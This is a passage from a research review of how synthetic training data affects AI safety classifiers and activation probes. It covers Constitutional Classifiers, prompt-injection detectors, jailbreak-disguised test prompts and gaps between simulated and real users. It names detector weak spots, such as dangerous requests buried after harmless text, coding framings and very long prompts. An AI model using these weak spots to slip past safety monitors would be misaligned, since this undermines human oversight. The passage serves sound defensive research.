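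Their precautions did not remove every shortcut. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, labels 88.9% of the training data correctly. It associates words such as "crisis" and "emergency" with high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" with low stakes. The researchers had used such a classifier to find and discard the messages with the most misleading words, but the probe still learned some of these associations. It flagged a message from someone who had left through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Randomizing tone and language did not prevent this, because the words went with the label whatever the tone.

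The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets. Five came from people and covered harmful requests to a chatbot, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The sixth, a set of tool-use conversations, was synthetic. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.916 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on the synthetic test messages. This means a probe ranked a low-stakes message above a high-stakes one about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the test messages.

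This is good transfer for a probe that had seen no real text, but the test was easier than deployment would be. The researchers discarded ambiguous messages and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe's score measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. When the researchers labelled samples themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time overall, but only 75% on the prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

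It is unclear how much the random styles contributed, because McKenzie and colleagues did not train a comparison probe on text in a single style. In a related test within the synthetic data, they trained probes on messages that shared one property, such as language or tone, and tested them on messages where that property differed. None of the four properties they tested had a significant effect on accuracy, so a probe trained on one tone, for example, also worked on the other three.

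If so, randomizing these properties may have been largely unnecessary. The probe uses the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which has already learned to connect a French sentence with its English equivalent. A classifier that starts from such activations may need less variety of style than a network that learns from pixels. The loss on the outside datasets would then come mostly from something else, such as the subject matter or structure of the conversations. It's also possible that GPT-4o's four tones are quite alike, and that the probe would have done poorly on the way angry people really write. A test on synthetic text can't show which explanation is right.

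McKenzie and colleagues improved their synthetic-data probes considerably by continuing to train them on small samples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, from four of the outside datasets. Thirty-two examples were enough to raise the mean AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model in the comparison. When target examples were few, probes trained first on synthetic data did far better than probes trained on the target examples alone, and they were still ahead at 256 examples. Training on both kinds of data at once worked slightly less well than training on the synthetic data first.

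### From written rules to training examples

Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Sharma and colleagues developed at Anthropic, uses a longer pipeline and faces people trying to get past it. One of its two classifiers checks what the user sends, and the other checks the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. The version with the fullest published tests covers chemical weapons.

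The pipeline begins with the constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain language. The forbidden list includes acquiring and producing the most dangerous chemicals. The much longer permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, and harmless requests about other subjects. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

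Some permitted entries reuse the forbidden list's vocabulary of chemical production in harmless settings, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, and increasing one's concentration at work. This is presumably to keep the classifier from relying on single words the way McKenzie's probe did.

A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes user queries covering every category, along with harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another model removes any refusals.

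The developers then transform the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompts, wrapping the requests in known jailbreaking techniques, and combining several of these changes in one example. They also add harmless material from outside contractors. An earlier version of the system also included attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The developers left these out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples from that process were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

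Later systems also describe both harmful and acceptable content in writing. The constitution of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, pairs each harmful behaviour with legitimate contexts for the same topic, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the synthetic examples based on the permitted list, keeping the contractors' harmless material in both cases. The examples improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate by more than 40%. Leaving out any one of the list's three groups of subjects also made the classifiers worse. The researchers explain that the classifier learns the boundary between harmless and harmful text from these examples. Part of the effect may also resemble what happened to the trip-planning classifier. Without synthetic harmless examples, nearly everything machine-written in the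 training set would be harmful, and the classifier could learn to flag machine-written text.

### Detection and the number of transformations

Sharma and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to a randomization ablation for a safety classifier. They trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and measured the true-positive rate while holding the false-positive rate below fixed limits. Detection generally rose with more transformations. They plot this trend but don't discuss its size. The experiment used a quarter of the usual training text, so the gain could be larger or smaller at full scale.

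To measure detection, they needed attacks that the classifiers had not effectively seen already. They started from ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised each one in many ways, combining published jailbreaks, methods their own testers had found, and text changes such as ciphers and translations. A disguise can garble a question until nobody could answer it, so they kept only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model without safety training. They also compared each reply with the reply to the undisguised question, and discarded the prompt if the two had too little in common. This comparison is a practical check that a transformation has preserved the label.

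Some of these disguises matched the transformations used in training. The researchers therefore set aside 5,681 attempts built only from techniques and transformations that were absent from training, including new jailbreaks and some designed to beat a system with classifiers. The chatbot blocked more than 95% of the held-out attempts with its classifiers and 14% without them.

This is much better evidence of transfer than a test on more of the same synthetic data, because a classifier that had memorized the training transformations would have failed on new ones. However, the 5,681 attempts all pursue the same ten questions, so they vary much more in attack structure than in content. They are also less new to the output classifier than to the input classifier. The transformations change what the user sends, but the output classifier sees only the reply, which may look much like the replies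 in its training data. It did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because unusual jailbreaks often make the chatbot produce lower-quality replies, which look more suspicious.

The developers also chose thresholds partly by how many attempts in their jailbreak dataset the classifiers caught, and partly with real conversations from WildChat, which helped keep false alarms low. The style hypothesis requires thresholds set on generated text alone. The developers measured false alarms separately on Anthropic's own traffic.

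The trend can't be credited to style either, because the experiment counted jailbreaking techniques as transformations alongside paraphrases and translations. The whole gain might come from the jailbreaks, which would be unsurprising because the test attempts were jailbreaks too, and a classifier trained on many ways to hide a request is better prepared for a new one. Separating the two effects would take one series of classifiers trained with only paraphrases and translations added and another with only jailbreaks added. The published results don't include this comparison.

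### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only the style of a safety classifier's training data and then test the classifier on real traffic. The trip-planning study has the right design, but its users had no reason to disguise what they wanted, and mistaking a hotel enquiry for a flight enquiry is very different from missing an attack.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) varies the style of safety data, but for a chatbot's own refusals rather than a separate classifier. It fine-tuned a Llama model on 10,000 ordinary instructions written as lists or as poems, since such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. It also mixed in 50 safety examples, trying six styles in turn. With list-style instructions, attacks succeeded less often when the mix included the original safety examples, which had diverse styles, or versions with the style removed. But only safety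 examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems. If classifiers behave similarly, a broad mixture of styles would help somewhat but could still leave a gap wherever the real style is missing from the mixture. Checkervarty reports a related result for probes, finding that a concept needs more synthetic data mainly when examples of one kind of conversation can't substitute for examples of another.

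The missing experiment would be simple. A developer would fix a list of requests and attack structures and generate two training sets of equal size from it, one in the generator's default style and one in random styles. They would train a classifier on each set and set each threshold to flag, say, 0.1% of harmless synthetic messages. They would then compare the classifiers' false-positive rates on logged harmless conversations and their detection rates on real attacks.

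The harmless half of the test mainly needs a large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations, enough to notice a large problem but too few to compare false-positive rates near 0.1%. With 100,000 conversations, rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would produce about 100 and 200 false positives, a clear difference. The attacks are harder to obtain because they would have to come from people trying to get past a working system.

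## How machine-written text differs from what people send

Style randomization depends on the generator producing messages like the real ones reasonably often, and this can be checked even without the missing experiment. Several recent studies compared what language models and people wrote when given the same tasks. Others trained or tuned detectors on one collection of messages and tested them on another.

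### Short, blunt and incomplete messages

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Normally a language model plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and collected three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, with the same agent.

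The models wrote longer, more polite messages than people did. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Words such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. When the agent asked one customer for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began with "Sure!", answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

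Some of the differences are in content as well as wording. One simulator gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. GPT-4o offered to try something else more than twice as often as people did, while people were more likely to complain.

Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people in four kinds of behaviour, and communication style was the least realistic. The best style score among the 16 simulators in their main results was 60.8, while different groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. For the other three kinds of behaviour, the best simulators scored between 83 and 89, within ten points of the human figures.

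Simulated customers were also easier to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the role-play instructions.

These differences would not all affect a classifier equally. Odunlami and colleagues' bound depends on how much more common a kind of message is in reality than in training. Messages without polite words made up 51.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 84.7% of people's, a ratio of only 1.7, so training data from GPT-4o would still include plenty of them. Very short messages, however, were 29 times as common among people. Wrongly flagging all of them would raise a classifier's false-alarm rate by one percentage point on GPT-4o's text and 29 points on people's. Asking for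 various lengths helps only if some are short enough, and the shortest length that McKenzie and colleagues asked for was about 20 words.

The people in this study were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, and none of them was trying to get past a classifier.

### The distance between real and simulated users

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 real conversations from WildChat for each of two kinds of task, coding and writing. They used a language model to summarize what each user had wanted, then had each of 24 simulators pursue the same goals in new conversations with a fixed assistant.

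To compare the two sets, the researchers had another model describe each user's behaviour under six headings, including how the user made requests, gave background and phrased things. They converted the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters. They then measured how the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. As a baseline, they measured the divergence between the original users and other real users with similar goals.

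| Compared with the original users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

UserLM-8b is a small model trained to imitate users, and its training data included WildChat, so its scores may overstate how well it does so. Mixing two simulators by randomly choosing one for each conversation usually brought the result slightly closer to real users, though some mixtures did worse than the better of their two simulators alone. Compared with other real users, even the best mixtures in the table were about eight times as far from the original users on coding and twenty times as far on writing.

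Mixing simulators helps so little partly because many of them behave alike, especially those from the same family. A developer who uses five generator models to avoid one model's habits may get much less than five times the variety. The shared habits may come from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before that training than after.

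Machine-written text differs from real adversarial traffic in much the same way that simulated customers differ from real ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it rarely reproduced those who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and it invented users full of greetings and gratitude. Using vectors made from descriptions of users' behaviour, a linear classifier could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

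These numbers may not carry over to safety classifiers. When Mehri and colleagues skipped the behaviour descriptions and compared the conversations directly, every simulator looked close to real users. They consider this misleading, because the simulated conversations shared words and subjects with the real ones. But subject matter is a large part of what a safety classifier needs to recognize, and the gap might not affect a classifier that ignores how something is said. Both studies concern user simulation and neither involved training a safety classifier, so applying their results to classifiers is an inference.

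Harmful messages are harder to simulate than ordinary ones because developers train models not to write them. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) got around this training by altering the models' activations, then had the models write toxic versions of neutral sentences. They used this synthetic text to train other models to remove toxicity. Those models performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written toxic text, and Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the synthetic text's small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. Telling a model to sound angry doesn't necessarily widen that vocabulary.

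Synthetic text may lack some content entirely. *YouthSafe*, a 2025 project on risks to young chatbot users, produced synthetic conversations for 78 of its 91 types of risk. It reports that some of the other 13 were unrelated to what is said in a conversation, but that language models consistently refused to write some of the most severe ones.

### Recognizing the source instead of the harm

A classifier trained on several collections of text can learn to recognize which collection a message came from. If one collection is all harmful and another all harmless, the classifier can use this source shortcut to label every training message correctly, but the shortcut doesn't help with messages from anywhere else. The trip-planning classifier learned a shortcut of this kind when it treated machine-written style as a sign of certain classes.

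In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such problems could inflate test scores. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, and tested them in two ways. The first, ordinary cross-validation, pools all the datasets and repeatedly tests on a random fifth. The second, testing on a held-out source, trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

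| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The effect is clearer in single datasets, such as the harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A Llama probe trained on some of these emails flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained on none of them flagged 17.4%.

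Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

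To look for shortcuts inside a probe, Fomin compared the weight of each feature before and after removing a dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with every dataset in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, then the retention of the feature is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the probe relies on the feature whichever datasets it trains on. A low or negative value means the feature's usefulness depends on a particular dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe counted as shortcuts. Yet deleting all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

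Seven standard fixes, including giving some examples more weight and training the probe to ignore differences between datasets, also failed to close the gap. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a 1.75-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. The largest loss came from deleting the parts of the activations that best identified a prompt's source, while deleting random parts made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so removing source shortcuts after the data is generated can damage the classifier. That is a reason to prevent them during generation.

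These datasets include real company emails and entries from a prompt-attack competition as well as machine-written jailbreaks, so the results measure how much performance drops when the source changes in general. The drop from synthetic text to real traffic could be smaller or larger. A developer with only synthetic data could run a similar test by holding out everything from one generator model. That would be stricter than a random split, but still fairly easy if the generators resemble one another as much as the simulators did.

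*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes another check, which needs no outside text, for a system that sorts Portuguese legal communications and was trained mostly on synthetic examples. The system's developers train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as the length of a message or the presence of a phrase. If that classifier predicts the label better than it would with shuffled labels, the synthetic data contains a shortcut. They also plant shortcuts to confirm that the test can find them. The test would catch a generator that makes harmful messages longer than harmless ones. However, it can't detect shortcuts in features that nobody thought to measure, or show that the synthetic data is missing a kind of real message.

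### Harmless messages that look like attacks

Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, in *PIDS-Bench*. The harmless half of their training data is close to the synthetic data a developer might use, because GPT-4o-mini paraphrased nearly all of it from public collections of prompts and the rest came from templates.

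Shire and Kim's best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that mention security, system prompts or similar subjects, it flagged 31.4% of the 872 from public collections and 48.1% of the 600 that the researchers wrote for this test.

The obvious repair is to add such prompts to the training data with the label "harmless". Shire and Kim added 419 and retrained two detectors. The false-positive rates were:

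| Harmless test prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added prompts nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that resembled them but reduced false alarms little on prompts from other sources. Using 100, 200 or 300 added prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference. A developer who tested only on prompts written to order would have thought the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts that matched the public collections, which might have worked better.

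The difference between paraphrased and original text probably isn't the main cause. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but 5% of those from Dolly, another public collection, which supplied only 68 prompts. The form of the request had a stronger influence. The detector flagged 59% of prompts with explicit instructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the others. People often give chatbots harmless instructions like these. The source still made a difference after the researchers accounted for this, but a smaller one.

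Changes of subject and format caused other failures. DistilBERT caught nearly all attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms but only 43.5% of those phrased as requests about code. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though the share varied widely between training runs. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in a data format, embedded them in other text or put an official-looking instruction before them, DeBERTa flagged 81% of them. The prompts came from sets that already caused many false alarms, so the format accounts for only part of that figure.

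These are stress tests, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector changed with the test. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier stayed competitive on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

### Tests on collected conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, kept the detector and the attacks the same and changed only the harmless conversations. Their detector scores a message by how closely the gradients it produces in a language model resemble those produced by known unsafe prompts. The attacks were 537 conversations in which people tried to jailbreak a model over several turns.

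The detector's AUROC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were polished, always on topic, and covered subjects such as cooking and travel. Real users also role-play, get upset and ask about sensitive subjects.

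The two sets differ in more than realism. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, while the researchers had matched the WildChat sample to the attacks in length. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake. The size of the drop is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of machine-written style. It does show that an easy set of harmless conversations can make a mediocre detector look almost perfect.

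*WildGuard* (2024) describes a moderation classifier trained on synthetic prompts, real conversations and examples written by annotators. Removing only the real conversations lowered its F1 score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot. Removing only the ordinary synthetic prompts lowered scores by 2.5 to 3.7 points on other tests. However, *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that a classifier can lose points on ToxicChat by following a different policy, because the dataset labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately and includes many borderline cases.

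Synthetic text can also extend a classifier to specialist subjects. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, trained one on synthetic prompts about finance, medicine and law, together with real conversations and human-written safety examples. It beat the WildGuard classifier by up to 8.9% on expert-labelled test prompts from those three fields. But the same process generated the test prompts and the synthetic training prompts, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would handle questions from real customers or patients.

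Synthetic data can be essential for enforcing a company's own rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier for the gaming platform Roblox. Without synthetic data, the classifier's F1 score on a benchmark built around Roblox's policies fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, because public datasets don't cover those policies. Real conversations seem to help a classifier handle the way people write, and synthetic ones can teach it categories for which nobody has collected examples. But removing one type of data changes the subjects, the labels and usually the amount of training text as well as the style, so none of these tests isolates the effect of style.

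Results from related tasks are mixed. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that, on some ordinary tasks, classifiers trained on text from several generator models were competitive with classifiers trained on real data. In *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which covers toxicity in gaming chat, adding 5% synthetic data raised the F1 score from 0.597 to 0.623. The other four proportions tested all lowered the score, so the one improvement could be luck.

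### What a style instruction can change

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by giving it better instructions. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and formality, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after mistakes. They then compared it with people and with the default simulator on 50 tasks:

| | People | Default instructions | New instructions |
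|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The instructions corrected about half of the excess politeness and about half of the tendency to say everything at once. But they doubled the expressions of uncertainty, which had been about right before, and failed to increase emotion as intended. Overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This result comes from one prompt on one model, and Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that prompting can't work.

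The result is less discouraging for training a classifier than for simulating the average customer. A simulator has to match the real proportions of each style, but a training set only has to include enough of each style for the classifier to learn from. A training set that is 28% polite contains plenty of impolite messages. Too many dashes do little harm if they are equally common in harmful and harmless examples.

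A developer can probably correct any difference that is easy to name. Politeness, formality, spelling and language all respond to instructions to some extent, and ordinary software can fix other differences by deleting dashes or cutting messages to three words. It is harder to know which differences to look for. GPT-5-mini used more dashes without being asked to, and the change might have gone unnoticed without human conversations for comparison. The right list of styles can also go out of date, because both ordinary requests and jailbreaks change over time, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes.

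Even a perfect list of style instructions would leave differences in content. A style instruction can turn a question about system prompts into slang or Hindi, but it can't add that question to a training set if the generator never produced it. It also can't supply the severe cases that a generator refuses to write.

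## Missing kinds of conversation, length and structure

How much these gaps in content matter depends on whether a classifier trained on one kind of conversation can handle the others. Checkervarty measured this for probes. Kramár and colleagues studied the related problem of a short attack buried in a very long prompt.

### Three concepts and fourteen kinds of conversation

Checkervarty trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could hurt someone who followed them, and replies that do what the user asked. Each of the fourteen test sets represents one kind of conversation, and together they contain 6,462 conversations.

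The four high-stakes sets are the chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-use traces that McKenzie and colleagues used. The four sets for harmful replies cover AI systems making decisions for institutions, everyday requests, requests that call for a refusal, and personal dilemmas. The six instruction sets contain different failures. In one the chatbot refuses a harmless question, in another it contradicts a document the user supplied, and in two others it answers the previous question again. The two conversations in each instruction pair differ only in the final reply, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the topic.

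Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt defined the concept, gave one example and asked for diverse conversations. A detailed prompt also described each kind of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these samples, with eight random draws at most sizes. Averaged over the four generators, the AUROCs were:

| Concept | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples | Trained on the test distributions |
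|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Instruction-following | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that the probes can learn all three concepts, so the shortfall elsewhere comes from the synthetic data.

The general instruction-following prompt asked for plenty of variety, including summaries, translations, formatting limits and questions that allow only yes or no. The probes still averaged an AUROC of only 0.71. With one generator, Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 samples to 0.71 at 590. Describing the right kinds of conversation raised the average by 0.13, although the detailed prompt also allowed longer conversations, which may have helped.

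Even these results depended partly on real data, because Checkervarty used a separate set of conversations from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training each probe. A developer without such conversations might do worse.

### The half-gain size

To compare how quickly probes learn, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each series of scores. If $A(n)$ is the AUROC after training on $n$ samples, the curve is

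$$A(n)=L+\frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets the curve's steepness. When $n=m$, the fraction equals half of $U-L$, so $m$ is the number of samples needed for half of the possible gain, which Checkervarty calls the half-gain size. A probe that rises from 0.5 towards 0.9 with a half-gain size of 20 would reach 0.7 after 20 samples.

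The half-gain size, $m$, measures how much data a probe needs, separately from how good it eventually becomes. Its median was 22 samples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of its variation (on a logarithmic scale), while the generator, the prompt and the model whose activations the probe read explained less than 10%. Individual estimates are rough. For a third of the curves that showed a gain, the plausible range for $m$ spanned more than a factor of ten.

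### Whether one kind covers another

Instruction-following might need more data simply because its tests contain six kinds of conversation instead of four. To check this, Checkervarty divided each training set by kind and trained three probes for every test: one on the test's own kind, one on all kinds mixed together, and one on every kind except the test's own. It also measured transfer AUROC by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other kinds from the same source.

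Checkervarty did this with generated conversations and again with real samples, meaning conversations from the same sources as the tests. The medians were:

| Samples | Concept | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, all kinds | Gain kept without own kind | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Generated | Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
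| Generated | Instruction-following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Real | High-stakes | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Real | Harmful replies | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Real | Instruction-following | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

No kind is especially hard to learn. A probe closes half the gap with 7 to 17 samples of the right kind, whatever the concept. The concepts differ in how much the other kinds help. A high-stakes probe trained without doctor–patient dialogues can learn most of what it needs from chatbot conversations, medical reports and tool traces. The other kinds help much less for instruction-following, where a probe trained only on real examples of needless refusals scored close to chance on all the other instruction failures.

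These results partly support the style hypothesis. If detecting attacks resembles detecting high stakes, a generator can omit some kinds of conversation without hurting detection much. But three concepts are too few to predict the result for a fourth, and none of these tests involved people disguising their requests.

Developers can estimate the cost from generated data alone. Let $R$ be the half-gain size for the mixed set divided by the one for the right kind, $K$ the number of kinds, and $T$ the transfer AUROC. If every kind can stand in for every other, $T$ is 1 and $R$ should be 1. If no kind helps with another, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ should be about $K$, because only one sample in $K$ is useful. Checkervarty draws a straight line between these extremes:

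$$\hat R=1+2(K-1)(1-T).$$

On real samples, this estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets. On generated samples, it was that close for 8 of 13, and it was too low for instruction-following, where a mixed set needed 6.3 times as many samples rather than the predicted 3.0. The kinds of conversation seem to resemble one another more in generated text than in real text, so a developer who checks only generated text may underestimate the problem. The estimate also covers only the kinds on the developer's list.

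### A gap that more samples did not close

With real samples of the same kind as the test, every probe reached a fitted level of 0.99 or 1.00. With generated samples of that kind, the median fitted level was only 0.95 for high-stakes, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.84 for instruction-following. According to Checkervarty, more generated samples of the same kind do not close this gap, because it comes from how the generator writes that kind of conversation.

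The curves behind those medians stop at 80 samples, so the fitted levels are partly extrapolations. A separate experiment went up to 540 samples, using a separate short prompt for each of the six instruction kinds. Three kinds reached fitted levels between 0.97 and 0.99, so generated text can be good enough. The other three levelled off between 0.78 and 0.85. In the worst case, the test consisted of questions about a text, and the wrong answers came from a more morally charged rewrite of it. The prompt left out a detail of form that the label depended on, and hundreds more samples from that prompt didn't supply it.

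Better prompts can improve the synthetic samples. For each of six test sets, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the actual conversations and write five prompts of about 500 words each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then generated 600 samples from every prompt. For each test set, samples from the best prompt matched or beat all the earlier training sets. The largest difference in final AUROC between the best and worst prompts for a test set was 0.23, though some of those five prompts deliberately departed from the original conversations. Among prompts that stayed close to the test, the half-gain size changed by less than a factor of 1.2, so a better description barely changed how many samples the probe needed.

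Claude had read the test conversations as well as the separate development ones, so these gains are probably larger than a developer could expect on unseen traffic. They also depend on having real conversations to describe, and the style hypothesis assumes that none are available.

The near-perfect scores for real samples should be discounted similarly, because those samples came from the same datasets as the tests and were labelled by the same methods. Fomin's results show how much a probe can gain from having seen a dataset before. Claude rejected about a fifth of the disputed labels it checked in the tool-use set. Only a probe trained on real tool traces, rather than newly generated ones, can learn the labeller's habits, including the mistakes.

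### Filters and pooled generators

A developer who can't improve the generator might try filtering its output. Checkervarty tested two filters. The lexical filter removed the samples that were easiest for a word-counting classifier to label, much as McKenzie and colleagues had removed messages with misleading words. The shape filter rebalanced the mix of conversation shapes. Across 1,080 trained probes, the lexical filter changed AUROC by −0.0001 and the shape filter by +0.0021, both well within the margin of error.

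Checkervarty applied the filters only to samples that language models had written to fool a probe, and these may contain fewer obvious shortcuts than ordinary generated text. Still, the null result makes sense if the main problem is missing material, because a filter can remove misleading samples or change their proportions but can't add a kind of conversation that nobody generated.

Combining several generators had mixed effects. Checkervarty pooled sets of 50 samples from each of the four generators. For high-stakes situations, mean AUROC rose steadily from 0.84 with one generator to 0.94 with all four, and the full pool beat the best single generator on every test. For harmful replies, pooling made almost no difference. For instruction-following, the full pool did worse than Llama alone on four of six tests.

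The full pool had four times as many samples as each single set, which could explain part of the high-stakes gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because going from 80 to 590 samples from a single generator raised the high-stakes score by at most 0.06. More generators seem to help when their samples are interchangeable, but otherwise a weak generator's samples may just dilute a stronger one's.

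### Style and kind compared

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes carried over between styles, and Checkervarty's carried over between kinds of conversation in generated text. This rough comparison suggests that neither style nor kind of conversation matters much for high-stakes probes.

On real text, however, the transfer AUROC between kinds fell from 0.98 to 0.87, and transfer between styles might fall too. Checkervarty didn't vary style separately, and no experiment measures both effects on the same probe.

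The kind of failure in the training examples matters much more clearly for instruction-following. Probes trained on real examples of one kind did little better than chance on the others.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that the probe's score could fall when a dangerous request came after a harmless one, such as a request for instructions for harassing people after one for a Barcelona itinerary. The harmless part seems to have shifted the verdict towards low stakes. In a long conversation, the harmless part can be thousands of times longer than the dangerous one.

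### Short attacks in very long prompts

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes only on short prompts, because long ones take a lot of compute to process. To test the probes on long prompts, they combined harmful requests with code from public repositories, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts, made the same way from ordinary coding questions, averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

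A linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. An attention probe also learns how much weight each token should have in that average. The other designs in this table rely on the highest score they can find:

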